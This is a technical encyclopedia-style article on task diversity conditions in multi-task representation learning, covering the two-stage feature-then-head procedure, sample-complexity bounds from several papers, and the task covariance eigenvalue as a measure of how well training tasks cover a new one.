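# Task diversity conditions in multi-task representation learning

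## Learning one representation from many tasks and using it on a new one

In multi-task representation learning, a machine learning model learns several prediction tasks together and builds a set of features that all of the tasks use. If these features also suit a new task, the model only has to learn how to combine a few features, which takes far fewer labelled examples than learning the task from raw inputs. A task diversity condition is a mathematical requirement on the training tasks under which this saving provably occurs. Roughly, the training tasks must together use every feature that the new task will need.

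The idea took its familiar form in the 1990s. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained a small neural network on simulated images of a road, each a single strip of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction. The network also predicted eight other quantities, such as the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two. All nine outputs used the same hidden layer, a set of 16 values that the network computed from the pixels.

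The shared network's steering error was 0.058, about 16% lower than the 0.069 of the best network trained on steering alone. It was trained on the same images, with extra labels for the related tasks. The gains varied by task. Error in predicting the brightness of the road surface fell by 30%, while error for the brightness of the centre line did not change. When Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images so that they no longer matched, the advantage disappeared. The benefit therefore came from information in the related tasks rather than from merely having more outputs.

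Caruana trained all tasks in parallel, including the task of interest, whereas in most later theory the model learns its features first and then uses them on the new task. He also had no definition of when tasks are related, listed finding one among the most important open problems in the field, and doubted that any theory would reliably predict which tasks help each other. Diversity conditions partly avoid this problem because they assume that the tasks share features and require that the training tasks, as a set, cover them.

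### Tasks, representations and heads

A task is a prediction problem given by a source of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input of $d$ numbers and $y$ is the number to predict. All tasks share a representation $\phi$, a function that turns an input into $k$ features, with $k$ usually much smaller than $d$. The learner finds $\phi$ from the training tasks and then uses it on new tasks. Each task also has its own head, a function from the features to a prediction. The simplest head is linear and predicts the weighted sum of the features, $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$, where $w$ is a vector of $k$ weights.

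| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | number of training tasks | 20 |
| $n$ | labelled samples per training task | 5,000 |
| $m$ | labelled samples on the new task | 100 |
| $d$ | numbers that describe one input | 1,000 |
| $k$ | features in the representation | 10 |

Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task is to decide whether a photograph belongs to one particular class. All the tasks take the same kind of input, and one hopes the same visual features are useful for all of them. A head for zebras and a head for bicycles would then differ only in how they weight those features.

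A loss function scores each prediction, and this theory usually uses the squared error. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over fresh data from the task. Because labels contain noise, even the best possible predictor has some risk, so the theorems bound the excess risk, which is the learned predictor's risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor for that task.

### The two-stage procedure

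Most of the theorems concern one simple procedure. In the first stage the learner fits a single representation and $T$ heads together, by minimising the average loss over all $nT$ training samples:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\dots,w_T}\ \frac{1}{2nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{t,i}-\langle w_t,\phi(x_{t,i})\rangle\big)^2 .$$

Call the resulting representation $\hat\phi$. The learner keeps it, throws the $T$ heads away, and turns to the new task. In the second stage $\hat\phi$ stays frozen and only a new head moves:

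$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i-\langle w,\hat\phi(x_i)\rangle\big)^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression with $k$ unknowns. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyses the same two stages for other losses and for heads that need not be linear. In both versions, the learner has no labels for the features and must infer $\phi$ from task labels, which depend on $\phi$ only through the heads.

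In practice, the second stage is commonly done by linear probing, which means freezing a large pretrained network and training one new linear layer on top of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes linear probing as a way to adapt a model that takes little compute and as a standard check on the quality of the model's features. According to the survey, however, a frozen network cannot adjust to inputs unlike its training data, and good scores on clean benchmarks may hide this limitation.

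A very small $m$ can be enough. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), simple heads on frozen features from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv3, reached 74.0% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 87.1% with sixteen, over 11 datasets, with text serving as additional samples. These scores show that frozen features can suffice, but they don't test the first stage above, the joint fit on $T$ labelled tasks, because CLIP learned from images paired with captions and DINOv3 from images without labels.

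### How large the saving is

The arithmetic is easiest when the representation is linear too, so that $\phi(x)=B^\top x$ for some matrix $B$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. A learner that ignores the training tasks and runs linear regression on the new task has an excess risk of order $d/m$. For the two-stage procedure, given diverse training tasks, Du and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\frac{dk}{nT}+\frac{k}{m}.$$

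The term $k/m$ accounts for the error from fitting the new head. The term $dk/(nT)$ accounts for the error in the learned features, which all $nT$ training samples help reduce.

Suppose $d = 1000$, $k = 10$ and the noise variance is one, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 training tasks of 5,000 samples each, $dk/(nT)$ is 10,000/100,000, or 0.1. With 100 samples on the new task, $k/m$ is also 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Linear regression from scratch needs $m = 5{,}000$ to reach the same value. With unlimited training data, the ratio between the two sample sizes on the new task would approach $d/k$, which is 100. The procedure uses more data in total, because it needs 100,000 training samples to reduce the number required on the new task by 4,900. This is worthwhile when old tasks have plentiful labels and the new one does not, as is typical in medicine.

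Counting unknowns helps explain the formula. Twenty separate regressions have $dT = 20{,}000$ weights to estimate, while the joint fit has $dk = 10{,}000$ for the shared matrix and $kT = 200$ for the heads. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) notes that many tasks share the burden of learning the representation, which a single task would carry alone. In the linear case, sharing begins to help on the training tasks themselves once $T$ exceeds $k$.

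More new-task data does not remove errors in the frozen features. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, bound the new-task error by $\delta^2 + k/m$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the subspace distance, the sine of the largest angle between the spans of the learned and true features. If $\delta^2$ is 0.1, a learner with more than about 10,000 new-task samples would do better to ignore the learned features, because $d/m$ is then below 0.1. Practitioners call this negative transfer, meaning that earlier learning makes the result worse.

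### What happens when no training task uses a feature

All of this assumes that the first stage can find the features, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose the true matrix has columns $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$, ten perpendicular directions in the input space, and every training head gives the tenth feature a weight of zero. Each training label is then a combination of $b_1^\top x$ to $b_9^\top x$ plus noise, so it doesn't depend on $b_{10}$. Replacing $b_{10}$ with any other direction would leave every prediction on every training task the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues use this case to show that no algorithm can recover the features accurately. More samples per task or more tasks of the same kind would not help.

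A new task may depend only on the tenth feature. Even if the learner has recovered the first nine directions exactly, its tenth column is an arbitrary direction in the remaining 991 dimensions. If that direction is effectively random and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best head on the frozen representation captures on average 1/991 of the signal, or about 0.1%. The training losses don't reveal this problem before the new task arrives, because they are all as low as they could be.

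The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose every training task is to identify the animal in the picture, and the new task is to decide whether the scene is at dusk. A network might encode the light by accident, but the training loss does not reward it for doing so. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the same problem for general representations. If no training head depends on some component of the true representation, the learner cannot distinguish that representation from a spurious one that differs only in that component.

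Heads can use a feature to varying degrees. If a few heads put a small weight on the tenth feature, the data contain a weak signal about it, and recovering it takes more samples. For linear heads, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the head vectors measures the strength of the weakest signal.

### What most of the theorems assume

The theorems differ in their diversity condition. They also rely on several less prominent conditions, which a reader should check before applying a bound.

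Du and colleagues assume that one true $\phi^*$ exists and that, for every training task and for the new task, the average label given the input is exactly a linear function of $\phi^*(x)$, so no task may have features of its own outside the shared $k$. Caruana had already found that this fits real networks poorly. The best size for the shared hidden layer usually grew as he added tasks, while the theory of the time held it fixed. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, still assume that a single representation works well for all tasks of interest, and that the observed tasks together represent the whole collection.

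In bounds like the one above, the new-task term shrinks at the same rate in $m$ however much training data there is, whereas in practice more pretraining seems to make later learning faster. To address this mismatch, Fukuchi and colleagues change the first stage to pick the representation whose most complex head is as simple as possible, and they prove that the rate in $m$ then improves as $n$ grows. The proof needs a class of representations with particular properties, and they leave constructing a concrete one as an open problem.

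The learner's model class must also contain the true representation $\phi^*$, a condition called realizability. If the tasks share twelve features and the learner allows for only ten, or if the chosen network cannot compute $\phi^*$, the guarantee no longer applies. Tripuraneni and colleagues require the same of the heads. They also assume that inputs have the same distribution in every task. Du and colleagues relax this assumption when the features are linear.

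Many theorems assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of the first-stage loss. Because that loss multiplies the representation by the heads, it is not convex, so a descent method may stop short of the minimum, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Exact minimisation remains an assumption for deep networks, but recent work has largely removed the need for it when the features are linear. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) proves that gradient descent from a small random start is enough, provided that the second half of the run adds a penalty that keeps the representation and the heads at a similar scale. The average error on the training tasks is then of order $dk/(nT)$, which is the best that any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires a large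 $n$, of order $dk$ when the inputs are Gaussian. In the running example that means some 10,000 samples per training task, enough to learn each of those tasks tolerably well alone.

The procedure also assumes that the new task comes with $m$ labelled samples, which the learner uses to infer what to predict. If an agent trained on several tasks enters a new one without labelled samples, does the diversity of its training tasks still limit which reward or goal it pursues?

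## Two assumptions that tie training tasks to a new task

A guarantee about a new task needs an assumption about how that task relates to the training tasks, since otherwise the new task could depend on a feature that none of them uses. One option is to assume that a single random process generates all the tasks, old and new. The other is to treat the training tasks as fixed and assume that together they cover the features the new task uses. The choice determines whether more data per task can make up for having few tasks, and whether the guarantee applies to a typical new task or to every new task of a certain kind.

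### Tasks as random draws

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, models tasks as coming from an environment, a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks. The learner draws $T$ tasks from $Q$ and $n$ samples from each, and new tasks come from the same $Q$. In character recognition, for example, each task might be to tell one character from all the others. Baxter describes an experiment in which a learner learned a measure of image similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 new characters.

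In this model a good representation is one that suits tasks on average. Its error is

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}\sim Q}\Big[\min_{\text{head}}\ \text{risk of the head on } \phi\Big].$$

Baxter proves that for features computed by a small neural network with $W$ weights, order $W/\varepsilon^2$ tasks are enough, with order $(k+W/T)/\varepsilon^2$ samples each, ignoring logarithms. With high probability, $\mathrm{er}_Q$ then exceeds the average training error by at most $\varepsilon$. The term $W/T$ accounts for each task's share of the samples needed to learn the features. With 10,000 weights, ten features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires about a million tasks with a thousand samples each. These are upper bounds, so fewer tasks may be enough, but the number must still be large however many samples each task has.

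Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpen this result. For the whole two-stage procedure, they prove that the excess risk, averaged over new tasks, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

with constants that depend on how complex the representations and heads are. Unlike $dk/(nT)$, the term for learning the features, $1/\sqrt{T}$, does not contain $n$. Their theorem gives the new task as many samples as each training task, but Du and colleagues note that the same approach gives nothing better when $n$ is larger than $m$.

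The constants can be large. For linear features and noiseless yes-or-no labels, Maurer and colleagues recommend far more than $k^2d$ tasks, and $k^2d$ is 100,000 when $d=1000$ and $k=10$. This recommendation is pessimistic, since shared features beat separate learning on new tasks with at most 150 training tasks in simulations with $d=50$ and $k$ equal to 2 or 5, where $k^2d$ is 200 or 1,250.

### Why more samples per task do not remove the 1/√T term

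A better proof could not, in general, supply the missing $n$, as a short example from Maurer and colleagues shows. Each task in the example consists of a single input with a single label, so every sample from a task is the same pair. The learner gets only $T$ different pairs from $T$ tasks, and choosing a representation amounts to learning one ordinary task from $T$ samples. In general, the error of ordinary learning falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

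The same problem can arise with tasks that are richer and less artificial than single-point tasks. Suppose the learner may keep only one of two features, and each task in the environment depends on only one of them. With unlimited samples per task, the learner can identify the feature each training task uses, but it must still estimate which feature most tasks in the environment use. The share estimated from $T$ tasks has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{T})$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and half a point for 10,000. If the true share is within one standard error of one half, the learner will often keep the wrong feature, and its average loss will be higher by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

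Du and colleagues point out that the barrier drops to $1/T$ if a single representation suits every task perfectly. It does not vanish, because some features may be rare. If 5% of tasks use a certain feature, the probability that none of 20 random training tasks uses it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In that case, the learner cannot recover the feature.

### Training tasks that cover the new one

Many applications have few tasks and plenty of data on each, so a bound that improves only with $T$ explains little of why transfer works. Tripuraneni and colleagues give this reason for replacing Baxter's random tasks with fixed, diverse ones. Du and colleagues also use fixed, diverse tasks. The new task then doesn't have to resemble a random draw, but its head must be a combination of the training heads.

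A short calculation shows why all $nT$ samples then count. Suppose that the heads are linear, that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, and that the new head is $w_0=\sum_t a_t w_t$. Let $e_t(x)$ be the error of the jointly fitted predictor on training task $t$. If the new task combines the fitted heads with the same coefficients $a_t$, its error at $x$ is $\sum_t a_t e_t(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

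$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t a_t e_t(x)\Big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \Big(T\sum_t a_t^2\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[e_t(x)^2\big].$$

The last factor is the average squared error on the training tasks, which the joint fit reduces by using all the samples. The right-hand side does not depend on how well the $T$ tasks represent a wider population. The learner does not know the $a_t$, but it can use new-task samples to find a head that is at least as good, up to the usual error of $k/m$.

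In return, the user has to accept conditions that are not needed when tasks are drawn at random. The first condition is on the heads, which are unknown, so the user has to estimate them or justify the condition from knowledge of the tasks. If the only training task that uses some feature gives it a weight of 0.1, a new task that gives it a weight of 1 needs $a_t=10$, which multiplies the training task's squared error by 100.

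The calculation above also fails if the new task's inputs vary in ways that the training inputs do not. Du and colleagues therefore assume covariance dominance, which means that in every direction, the training inputs vary at least $c$ times as much as the new task's inputs. The feature-learning term in their bound grows as $1/c$. For instance, if a blood measurement hardly varies among the patients in the training data, the learner has little evidence about its effect. The user can check this condition without labels, and it only needs to hold for a constant fraction of the training tasks. Single-point tasks violate it because each one has inputs in only one direction.

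Baxter and Maurer et al. also do not need to assume that one representation fits all the tasks exactly, because they compare the learned representation with the best one available, even if that one fits poorly.

The two assumptions can hold together. Du and colleagues note that if the heads are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with similar variance in all directions, enough of them will cover the features with high probability. Such an environment has no rare features, and the faster rate applies.

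Without some knowledge of how the tasks relate, abundant data may not help. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) studies a different setting, in which all tasks have the same best classifier but some datasets are much more informative about it than others. A learner that knows how relevant each dataset is can reach an optimal rate. The paper proves that no method using only the samples can always match that rate, however large $n$ is. The proof uses a number of tasks that grows exponentially with $n$, so it does not rule out success with twenty tasks of 5,000 samples each.

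### Few tasks with much data, or many tasks with little

With twenty tasks of 5,000 samples each, the covering assumption is the useful one. Raising $n$ to 50,000 samples per task reduces its $dk/(nT)$ term from 0.1 to 0.01. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ term in the other bound stays at 0.22, even without its constants. The two bounds use different losses, so only their trends are comparable.

In the opposite case, each task is a person. For example, a model that completes sentences in email might learn from a great many users who each supply only a few messages. It is natural to assume that these tasks are drawn at random, since new users come from much the same population as old ones. The covering theorem of Du and colleagues does not apply, because it requires $n$ to be at least of order $d$. The bound of Maurer and colleagues is weak when $n$ is not well above $k$.

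*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) finds the smallest possible number of samples per task, $n$, for one kind of classification. The features are linear, and each head separates the two labels with a flat boundary in the $k$-dimensional feature space. The paper assumes that some shared representation, with suitable heads, labels every example correctly. If the inputs can have any distribution, $k+2$ samples per task are enough to learn the features, but $k+1$ are not.

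A simpler version of the problem shows how so little data can help. Suppose all tasks share one score that ranks the inputs, and an input is positive for a task if its score is above that task's cut-off. One sample from a task gives no information about the score, because some cut-off always fits it. If two samples from a task have different labels, the positive one must have the higher score. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that such pairs from order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ tasks are enough to learn the score. Ignoring constants, this is about 230,000 tasks when $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

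With $k$ features, a flat boundary can separate $k+1$ points in general position whatever their labels are, so every candidate representation fits the data equally well. With $k+2$ points, a wrong representation sometimes makes separation impossible, so the learner chooses the representation under which the fewest training datasets are inseparable.

To see that this works, suppose a representation has error $\varepsilon$ on some task. A large sample from that task, of roughly $k/\varepsilon$ points, will almost certainly be inseparable. Any inseparable set contains $k+2$ points that are inseparable by themselves, so a random handful of $k+2$ points has some chance of exposing the fault. That chance is small, and the number of tasks has to make up for it:

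$$T \ \text{ of order }\ dk^2\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2}.$$

For $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about a billion tasks when $k=2$ and more than $10^{21}$ when $k=10$. The result shows what is possible in principle, but it can't guide data collection for ten features. Fitting the head for a new task takes about $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or 1,000 when $k=10$, which is far more than the $k+2$ samples in each training task. The learner can therefore find good features without learning any training task well.

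Fewer tasks are needed when each task has more samples. With order $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ samples per task, about 2,300 in this example, Aliakbarpour and colleagues need order $dk^2/\varepsilon^4$ tasks. This number no longer grows exponentially in $k$, but it is still a billion here. If the learner stores all the training data and refits the features on all of it together with each new task's samples, order $d$ tasks are enough, or about a thousand. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ barrier does not apply to this method, because the new task's own samples help to choose the features. However, the learner never obtains a compact representation to reuse and has to repeat the joint fit for every new task.

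### A typical new task, or any new task in the span

If tasks are drawn at random, the guarantees apply to the average error on new tasks. Baxter points out that a low average error does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks, but it limits how common such tasks are. By Markov's inequality, if $\mathrm{er}_Q$ is 0.05, then at most 10% of new tasks can have an error of 0.5 or more, even with the best head. That may be acceptable for a company that serves many new users. The company can also estimate the average error by holding out some training tasks and treating them as new.

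But a hospital may want to add one particular diagnosis, and that diagnosis may be among the 10%. Covering addresses this case because the calculation above holds for any new head in the span of the training heads, however rare the task is. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore state their condition for the worst new task in a chosen class.

Some covering bounds, however, are average-case rather than worst-case. Du and colleagues prove the rate $dk/(nT)+k/m$ for an average over new heads that favour no direction much more than the others. For one fixed new task, their bound can be up to $k$ times larger.

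An example shows where this factor comes from. Suppose there are ten features and twenty training tasks, where each task uses one feature and two tasks share each feature. The average squared error on the training tasks is 0.01, all of it from the two tasks that use the tenth feature, which each have an error of 0.1. A new task that is equally likely to use any of the ten features inherits an expected error of at most 0.01, but one known to use the tenth may inherit 0.1. The training heads use all the features equally here, and the worst case would be worse if they used the tenth one less.

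## Measuring diversity when each task is a linear function of the features

For linear heads, an eigenvalue of a small matrix built from the training heads limits how much larger the error on a new task can be than the average error on the training tasks. This eigenvalue depends on the heads' directions as well as their number.

### The task covariance

Take the true heads $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and average the product of each with its own transpose:

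$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t w_t^\top .$$

This $k$-by-$k$ matrix $C$ is the task covariance. A unit vector $u$ represents a combination of the features, and $u^\top C u$, the average of $\langle w_t,u\rangle^2$ over the training tasks, measures how strongly the tasks use that combination. The diversity level $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, which equals the minimum of $u^\top C u$ over all unit vectors. If $\nu$ is zero, some combination has zero weight in every training task.

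Tripuraneni and colleagues define $\nu$ this way. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, use nearly the same matrix, built from each task's weights on the raw inputs, and take its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) instead defines diversity as the proportion of the variance among tasks that lies outside their shared subspace. A high value by this definition means that the tasks share less, and isn't evidence that they cover the shared features.

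### Why ν limits the error on a new task

The proof is short if the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their $d$ coordinates have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Suppose that the true matrix $B$ and the learned matrix $\hat B$ each have $k$ perpendicular columns of unit length. A task with head $w$ weights the raw inputs by the vector $Bw$, while a predictor on the learned features can only use weight vectors in the span of $\hat B$. With squared error and isotropic inputs, the excess risk is the squared distance between the two weight vectors. The best head on $\hat B$ therefore has an excess risk of

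$$w^\top M w,\qquad M=B^\top\big(I-\hat B\hat B^\top\big)B,$$

which is the squared length of the part of $Bw$ outside the learned subspace.

The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is $\delta^2$, the square of the subspace distance. Let $u$ be the corresponding unit eigenvector, the combination of features that the learned subspace misses most. Fitted heads can't do better than the best heads, so the average excess risk on the training tasks is at least

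$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t^\top M w_t\ \ge\ \delta^2\,u^\top C u\ \ge\ \nu\,\delta^2 .$$

For a new task with head $w_0$, the best head on the learned features has an excess risk of $w_0^\top M w_0$, which is at most $\delta^2\lVert w_0\rVert^2$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\text{new-task excess risk}\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w_0\rVert^2}{\nu}\times\text{average training excess risk}.$$

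Low training error therefore means the learned subspace is accurate in every direction, as long as $\nu$ is not close to zero. Fitting the new head from $m$ samples adds the usual error of order $k/m$.

The factor $1/\nu$ is the best possible without more information about the new head. Every inequality above becomes an equality if the learned subspace misses only the combination of features that the training tasks use least and the new head points along that combination. If the new head is known, $w_0^\top C^{-1}w_0$ can replace $\lVert w_0\rVert^2/\nu$ and is never larger. It equals the smallest value of $T\sum_t a_t^2$ over coefficients $a_t$ that combine the training heads into $w_0$, which is the factor that the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives.

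The argument assumes squared error and linear heads. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, by Tripuraneni and colleagues, replaces these assumptions with a more general condition.

### Three sets of ten tasks

Suppose there are two features and ten training tasks, and each head is a unit vector along one of the two axes. The last column of the table gives the factor $w_0^\top C^{-1}w_0$ for a new task with head $(0.6, 0.8)$.

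| Training heads | Eigenvalues of $C$ | $\nu$ | Largest eigenvalue divided by $\nu$ | Factor for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five on each axis | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| nine on the first axis, one on the second | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 6.8 |
| all ten on the first axis | 1 and 0 | 0 | infinite | no bound |

If the average training excess risk is 0.01, the best head for the new task has an excess risk of at most 0.02 with the even split. With the nine-to-one split, the limit is 0.068, or 0.1 if the new task uses only the second feature.

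When all ten heads lie on the first axis, the second column of $\hat B$ is arbitrary, even if the learner reaches zero excess risk on all ten tasks. If that column is perpendicular to the true second feature, the learner misses that feature's whole contribution to the new task, however much training data there is. That contribution has a variance of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, out of a total signal variance of 1.

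A set of tasks can also have $\nu=0$ when every task uses every feature. Suppose the tasks are to predict house prices in ten towns from each house's size and age. If every town has the head $(0.6, 0.8)$, the learner can identify only that combination of size and age. That combination is enough to predict prices in an eleventh town with the same ratio of weights, but a task with head $(0.8, -0.6)$, perhaps predicting heating costs, could lose its entire signal. So the tasks have to combine the features in different ways.

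### The largest possible ν and the condition number

The eigenvalues of $C$ add up to the average squared length of the heads. If every head has length one, the $k$ eigenvalues sum to one, so the smallest is at most $1/k$. With ten features, $\nu$ cannot exceed 0.1, so a value of 0.08 is close to the maximum. $\nu$ reaches the maximum only when the heads are spread equally across all directions. It is positive only if there are at least $k$ tasks, because fewer than $k$ vectors cannot span $k$ dimensions.

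The diversity assumption of Du and colleagues is that $\nu$ is within a constant factor of this maximum. They write it as $\sigma_k^2(W)\ge \text{constant}\times T/k$, where $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the training heads and $\sigma_k$ is its smallest singular value. Dividing by $T$ gives $\nu\ge\text{constant}/k$. When all heads have similar lengths, this is equivalent to bounding the condition number of $C$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Some papers use the singular values of $W$ instead, which gives the square root of this ratio. The nine-to-one split has a condition number of 9 using the eigenvalues of $C$ and 3 using the singular values of $W$.

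Tripuraneni and colleagues also define an average condition number, the mean eigenvalue divided by the smallest eigenvalue, which equals $1/(k\nu)$ for heads of length one. If new heads of length one are equally likely to point in any direction, their expected excess risk is at most $1/(k\nu)$ times the training average. For the worst new head, the factor is $1/\nu$. If the training heads are evenly spread and $k=10$, the factor is 1 on average and 10 in the worst case.

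A condition number can mislead when the heads differ in length. Tripling the length of the five heads on the first axis in the even split changes the eigenvalues to 4.5 and 0.5. The condition number rises to 9, the same as for the nine-to-one split, but $\nu$ is still 0.5 and the limit on a new task's error is no worse. Cai and colleagues prove that, in several models with linear features, the best achievable accuracy for the shared subspace depends on the eigenvalues only through the smallest one, $\nu$, while earlier upper bounds also grew with the largest.

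They also simulated 4,000 yes-or-no tasks with 200 samples each. Each task used the first feature, the second feature or neither. Raising the share of tasks that used the first feature soon stopped reducing the error, but raising the share that used the second from 1% to 3% reduced it substantially.

### Why counting tasks is not enough

Cai and colleagues give an example in which $T-1$ tasks lie on one axis and a single task lies on the other. The eigenvalues are $1-1/T$ and $1/T$, so increasing $T$ from 10 to 1,000 lowers $\nu$ from 0.1 to 0.001.

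The 990 extra tasks leave the information about the second feature unchanged. They lower $\nu$ because it is an average over tasks, but the product $T\nu$, which measures the total use of the weakest direction, stays at 1. Adding one more task on the second axis to the original ten would raise $\nu$ from 0.1 to 2/11, or about 0.18, and double $T\nu$. When two collections differ in size, it is therefore better to compare $T\nu$ than $\nu$ alone.

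The value of $\nu$ also depends on the units of the labels. Changing all labels from metres to centimetres multiplies both $\nu$ and the variance of the noise by 10,000, so the problem is no easier. A value of $\nu$ has a fixed meaning only after the labels are divided by the standard deviation of their noise.

### The inputs must cover the new task as well

Isotropic inputs vary equally in all directions, but real ones do not, so the proof also needs the covariance dominance condition of Du and colleagues. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs in training task $t$ and $\Sigma_0$ that of the new task. The condition is that for some $c>0$,

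$$v^\top\Sigma_t\,v\ \ge\ c\;v^\top\Sigma_0\,v\qquad\text{for every vector } v \text{ and every training task } t.$$

The constant $c$ enters the proof at one step. If a predictor's weight vector differs from the true one by $v$, its excess risk is $v^\top\Sigma_t v$ on training task $t$, and the same difference would cost $v^\top\Sigma_0 v$ under the new inputs. Each training error is therefore at least $c$ times what it would be under the new inputs. The rest of the argument goes through as before and gives

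$$\text{new-task excess risk}\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w_0\rVert^2}{c\,\nu}\times\text{average training excess risk}.$$

This bound depends equally on the inputs and the heads. With the even split of ten heads, $\nu$ is 0.5, and with identical inputs in all tasks the factor is 2 for a new head of length one. If one input, such as a patient's age, has a hundredth of the variance in the training data that it has in the new task, $c$ is at most 0.01 and the factor is at least 200. More varied heads could not make up for this, since $\nu$ is already at its maximum. If missing heads make $\nu=0$, the bound gives no guarantee, however varied the inputs are.

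The condition has to cover all $d$ input directions, including those outside the true subspace, because the learned subspace may be wrong in any direction. If some irrelevant measurement is constant in the training data, the learner could give it weight without affecting any training prediction, and predictions on the new task would then have an error that depends on that measurement.

For one training task, the largest possible $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. Estimating $\Sigma_0$ well requires more than $d$ inputs from the new task, so a user with 1,000 input dimensions and 100 labelled samples would also need unlabelled inputs.

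### When the features have no clear number

The number of features $k$ is harder to define when a collection of tasks uses a few features heavily and many others slightly. Suppose there are 100 features and the heads have length one on average. Ten eigenvalues of $C$ are 0.099, and the other ninety share the remaining 0.01 equally. Then $\nu$ is about 0.0001 and the factor $1/\nu$ is 9,000, so the bound for the worst new task is useless. Yet ignoring the ninety weak features would lose only 1% of the signal in the training tasks.

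For such cases Du and colleagues replace the limit on the number of features with a penalty on the size of the weights. The learner may use as many features as there are tasks, but large entries in the representation and the heads add to the loss. An effective rank, which they call the intrinsic rank, then takes the place of $k$. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the task covariance, it is

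$$r=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

In matrix terms, $r$ is the squared nuclear norm of the matrix of task weights divided by its squared Frobenius norm. It equals $k$ when all $k$ eigenvalues are equal and is smaller otherwise. The effective rank is 1.6 for the nine-to-one split and about 17 for the example with 100 features.

The penalty changes the scale of the features. Features that matter for many training tasks end up large in the learned representation, so a new head can use them with small weights. Features that hardly matter end up small and require large weights. Because the method also limits the length of the new head's weight vector, the head relies mainly on the features that mattered in training.

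The resulting bound does not contain $\nu$, because Du and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the new task. They draw its weights from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the task covariance of the training tasks, so the new task probably hardly uses the directions that the training tasks rarely use. A low effective rank therefore helps with new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but not with a new task that depends mainly on one of the ninety weak features. Du and colleagues also assume that the inputs have the same covariance in every task. The error falls more slowly with the number of samples than when $k$ is small and known.

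### Estimating ν from fitted heads

The true heads are unknown, so in practice one computes $\nu$ from fitted heads. The usual method is to train and freeze the representation, fit a head on its features for each training task, and compute the eigenvalues of the average of $\hat w_t\hat w_t^\top$.

In *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. At several points in training, they froze the network and recomputed the heads of all the tasks it had trained on so far. Refitting is important because heads saved at different times belong to different features. They trained with ProtoNet, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are nearest, and with MAML, which learns initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. The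 condition number fell during training with ProtoNet and ended lower than with MAML. Both methods learned from the same image collections, so the difference reflects the learned features more than the variety of the tasks.

The same data can be consistent with very different condition numbers. Bouniot and colleagues prove that, for two suitably chosen tasks, heads with a condition number near 1 can fit data generated by heads with a large one if the representation also changes. For example, suppose the true heads are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, which gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. If the network multiplies the second feature by 0.1, the heads $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ make the same predictions, and both eigenvalues are 1. This rescaling makes the estimate of $\nu$ a hundred times larger without making the tasks more diverse.

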